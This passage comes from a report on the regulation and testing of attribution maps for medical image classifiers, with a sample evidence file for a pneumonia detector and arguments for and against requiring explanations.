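The illustrative entry for an image classifier shows how short such a report can be. It describes integrated gradients on ResNet-50, with a heavily blurred reference image and 200 steps. It lists an integration error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps, an insertion score of 0.74 and a stability score of 0.18.

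Another laboratory could repeat most of that calculation, but the entry doesn't give the filler for the insertion test. It also gives no score for a random ranking, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. The checklist has no item for tests with users and no separate item for the software version, although the same method can give very different stability scores in two implementations. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not as a standard that the research community has adopted.

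The table sorts the texts by what a misleading explanation map could breach.

| Text | Kind | What a misleading map could breach |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Guidance | Probably nothing |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Requirements | The duty to let users interpret the output correctly |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Requirement | Possibly the duty to resist tampering |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Requirement, for Annex III systems | The duty to give a meaningful explanation, if the deployer relies on the map |
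| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification for a safety argument | The argument, if it relies on the map |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Nothing binding |
| FDA and partners' principles | Guidance | Nothing binding |
| Attribution checklist | Voluntary reporting list | Nothing, if the report gives the results honestly |

### An evidence file for the X-ray model

None of the four AI Act articles sets a pass mark for explanations, so the supplier has to choose its own pass marks and should write them down before testing. The file below is a made-up example for a pneumonia detector that shows radiologists RISE maps.

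| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps radiologists read frontal chest films of adults. Not for triage. The map shows which regions raise the score when they are visible, not which regions are diseased. |
| Versions | Network 3.2, explainer 1.4 and their software libraries, each with a checksum. The viewer hides the map if the versions don't match. |
| Settings | Score before conversion to a probability; 4,000 masks on a 6 by 6 grid; each region visible half the time; grey filler; stored random seed; one fixed colour scale. |
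| Known failures | Blurs objects smaller than a mask cell, which is about 37 pixels wide. Can't separate findings that always occur together. Untested on bedside films. |
| Monitoring | Every month, remove the token from 200 films that carry it and count the changed diagnoses. Record how often radiologists overrule the model, separately for each hospital. |
| Retest triggers | A new network, explainer or library; a new scanner, compression setting or hospital; six or more changed diagnoses in the monthly check; a newly published attack on RISE. |

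A product that explained its output through concepts would also need to record each concept's definition, example images and negative examples. The test results go in a separate table.

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled weights, 200 films | Average correlation between old and new maps below 0.2 | 0.05 | Pass |
| Pixel deletion, 500 films | Better than a random ranking with each of three fillers | Better with all three | Pass |
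| Planted marker, 200 films | Marker among the top 5% of pixels in at least 90% of films | 58% | Fail |
| Token removal, 1,000 films | Upper 95% confidence limit for changed diagnoses below 2% | 9 changed; limit 1.7% | Pass |
| Worst-case search, 100 films | Centre of the bright area moves more than 32 pixels in at most 5 films | 9 films | Fail |
| Certificate | None claimed | – | – |
| Reader study, 20 radiologists | Interval rules out a loss of more than 3 points in errors caught, compared with predictions alone | 2 points better; interval −5 to +9 | Inconclusive |

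The pass mark for token removal applies to the confidence limit because a system can perform better on a sample than it does overall. If 15 of the 1,000 diagnoses had changed, the observed rate would have been 1.5%, but the confidence limit would have been about 2.5%, and the system would have failed.

The supplier doesn't necessarily have to withdraw the map after a failed test, but it should record its response in the file. Loosening a pass mark after seeing the result would make the file useless as evidence. Because RISE often misses the planted marker, developers need another explainer to look for shortcuts, and the manual should warn radiologists that a dark corner of the map doesn't mean the network ignored that area. Because a search can find image changes that move the map, the viewer could show maps only for image files whose checksum matches the scanner's original. The reader study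 can't rule out harm, so the hospital could hide the map from radiologists until a larger study is complete.

The threshold for the monthly alarm also needs a calculation to justify it. If removing the token normally changes 0.9% of diagnoses, an alarm set at six or more changes among 200 films would go off by chance about once in eight years. If the rate rose to 5%, the alarm would go off in the first month 94% of the time.

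An assessor shouldn't rely on the file alone. She could choose her own films and repeat the token removal, which needs no access to the network's weights. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) show in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, that released explanations can disclose information about the model or its training data. The supplier should therefore also decide who may see the maps.

### Should regulators require explanations at all?

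One argument for requiring explanations is that people can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) makes this argument about consumers who are refused credit, insurance or a job. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. High overall accuracy doesn't help someone who suspects the system got their own case wrong.

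Performance testing detects a shortcut only if the shortcut fails somewhere in the test data. A collapsed-lung detector that relies on chest tubes, which are used to treat the condition, could therefore pass. An explanation might reveal the problem before an untreated patient is harmed.

Current explainers may not deliver these benefits. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that such methods are unlikely to reassure anyone reliably about an individual decision, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. The reader studies partly support this view, because heatmaps often failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice. Doctors also prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

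A law that requires an explanation but sets no standard for it could make things worse. The easiest way to comply is to add a plausible-looking heatmap, and a supplier has little reason to choose one that exposes its own product's faults. A radiologist might then trust the system more because it comes with a legally required explanation.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Someone refused a loan needs reasons for the decision, which a deployer can often give without analysing the network's internals. A regulator approving a pneumonia detector needs to know how often it fails and on whom, and testing measures this more directly than a heatmap does. Regulators could require performance tests at new hospitals, separate results for cases such as untreated patients, and interventions on suspected shortcuts. They could require evidence that an explanation is faithful, stable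 and useful only when a supplier displays it or relies on it in a safety argument.
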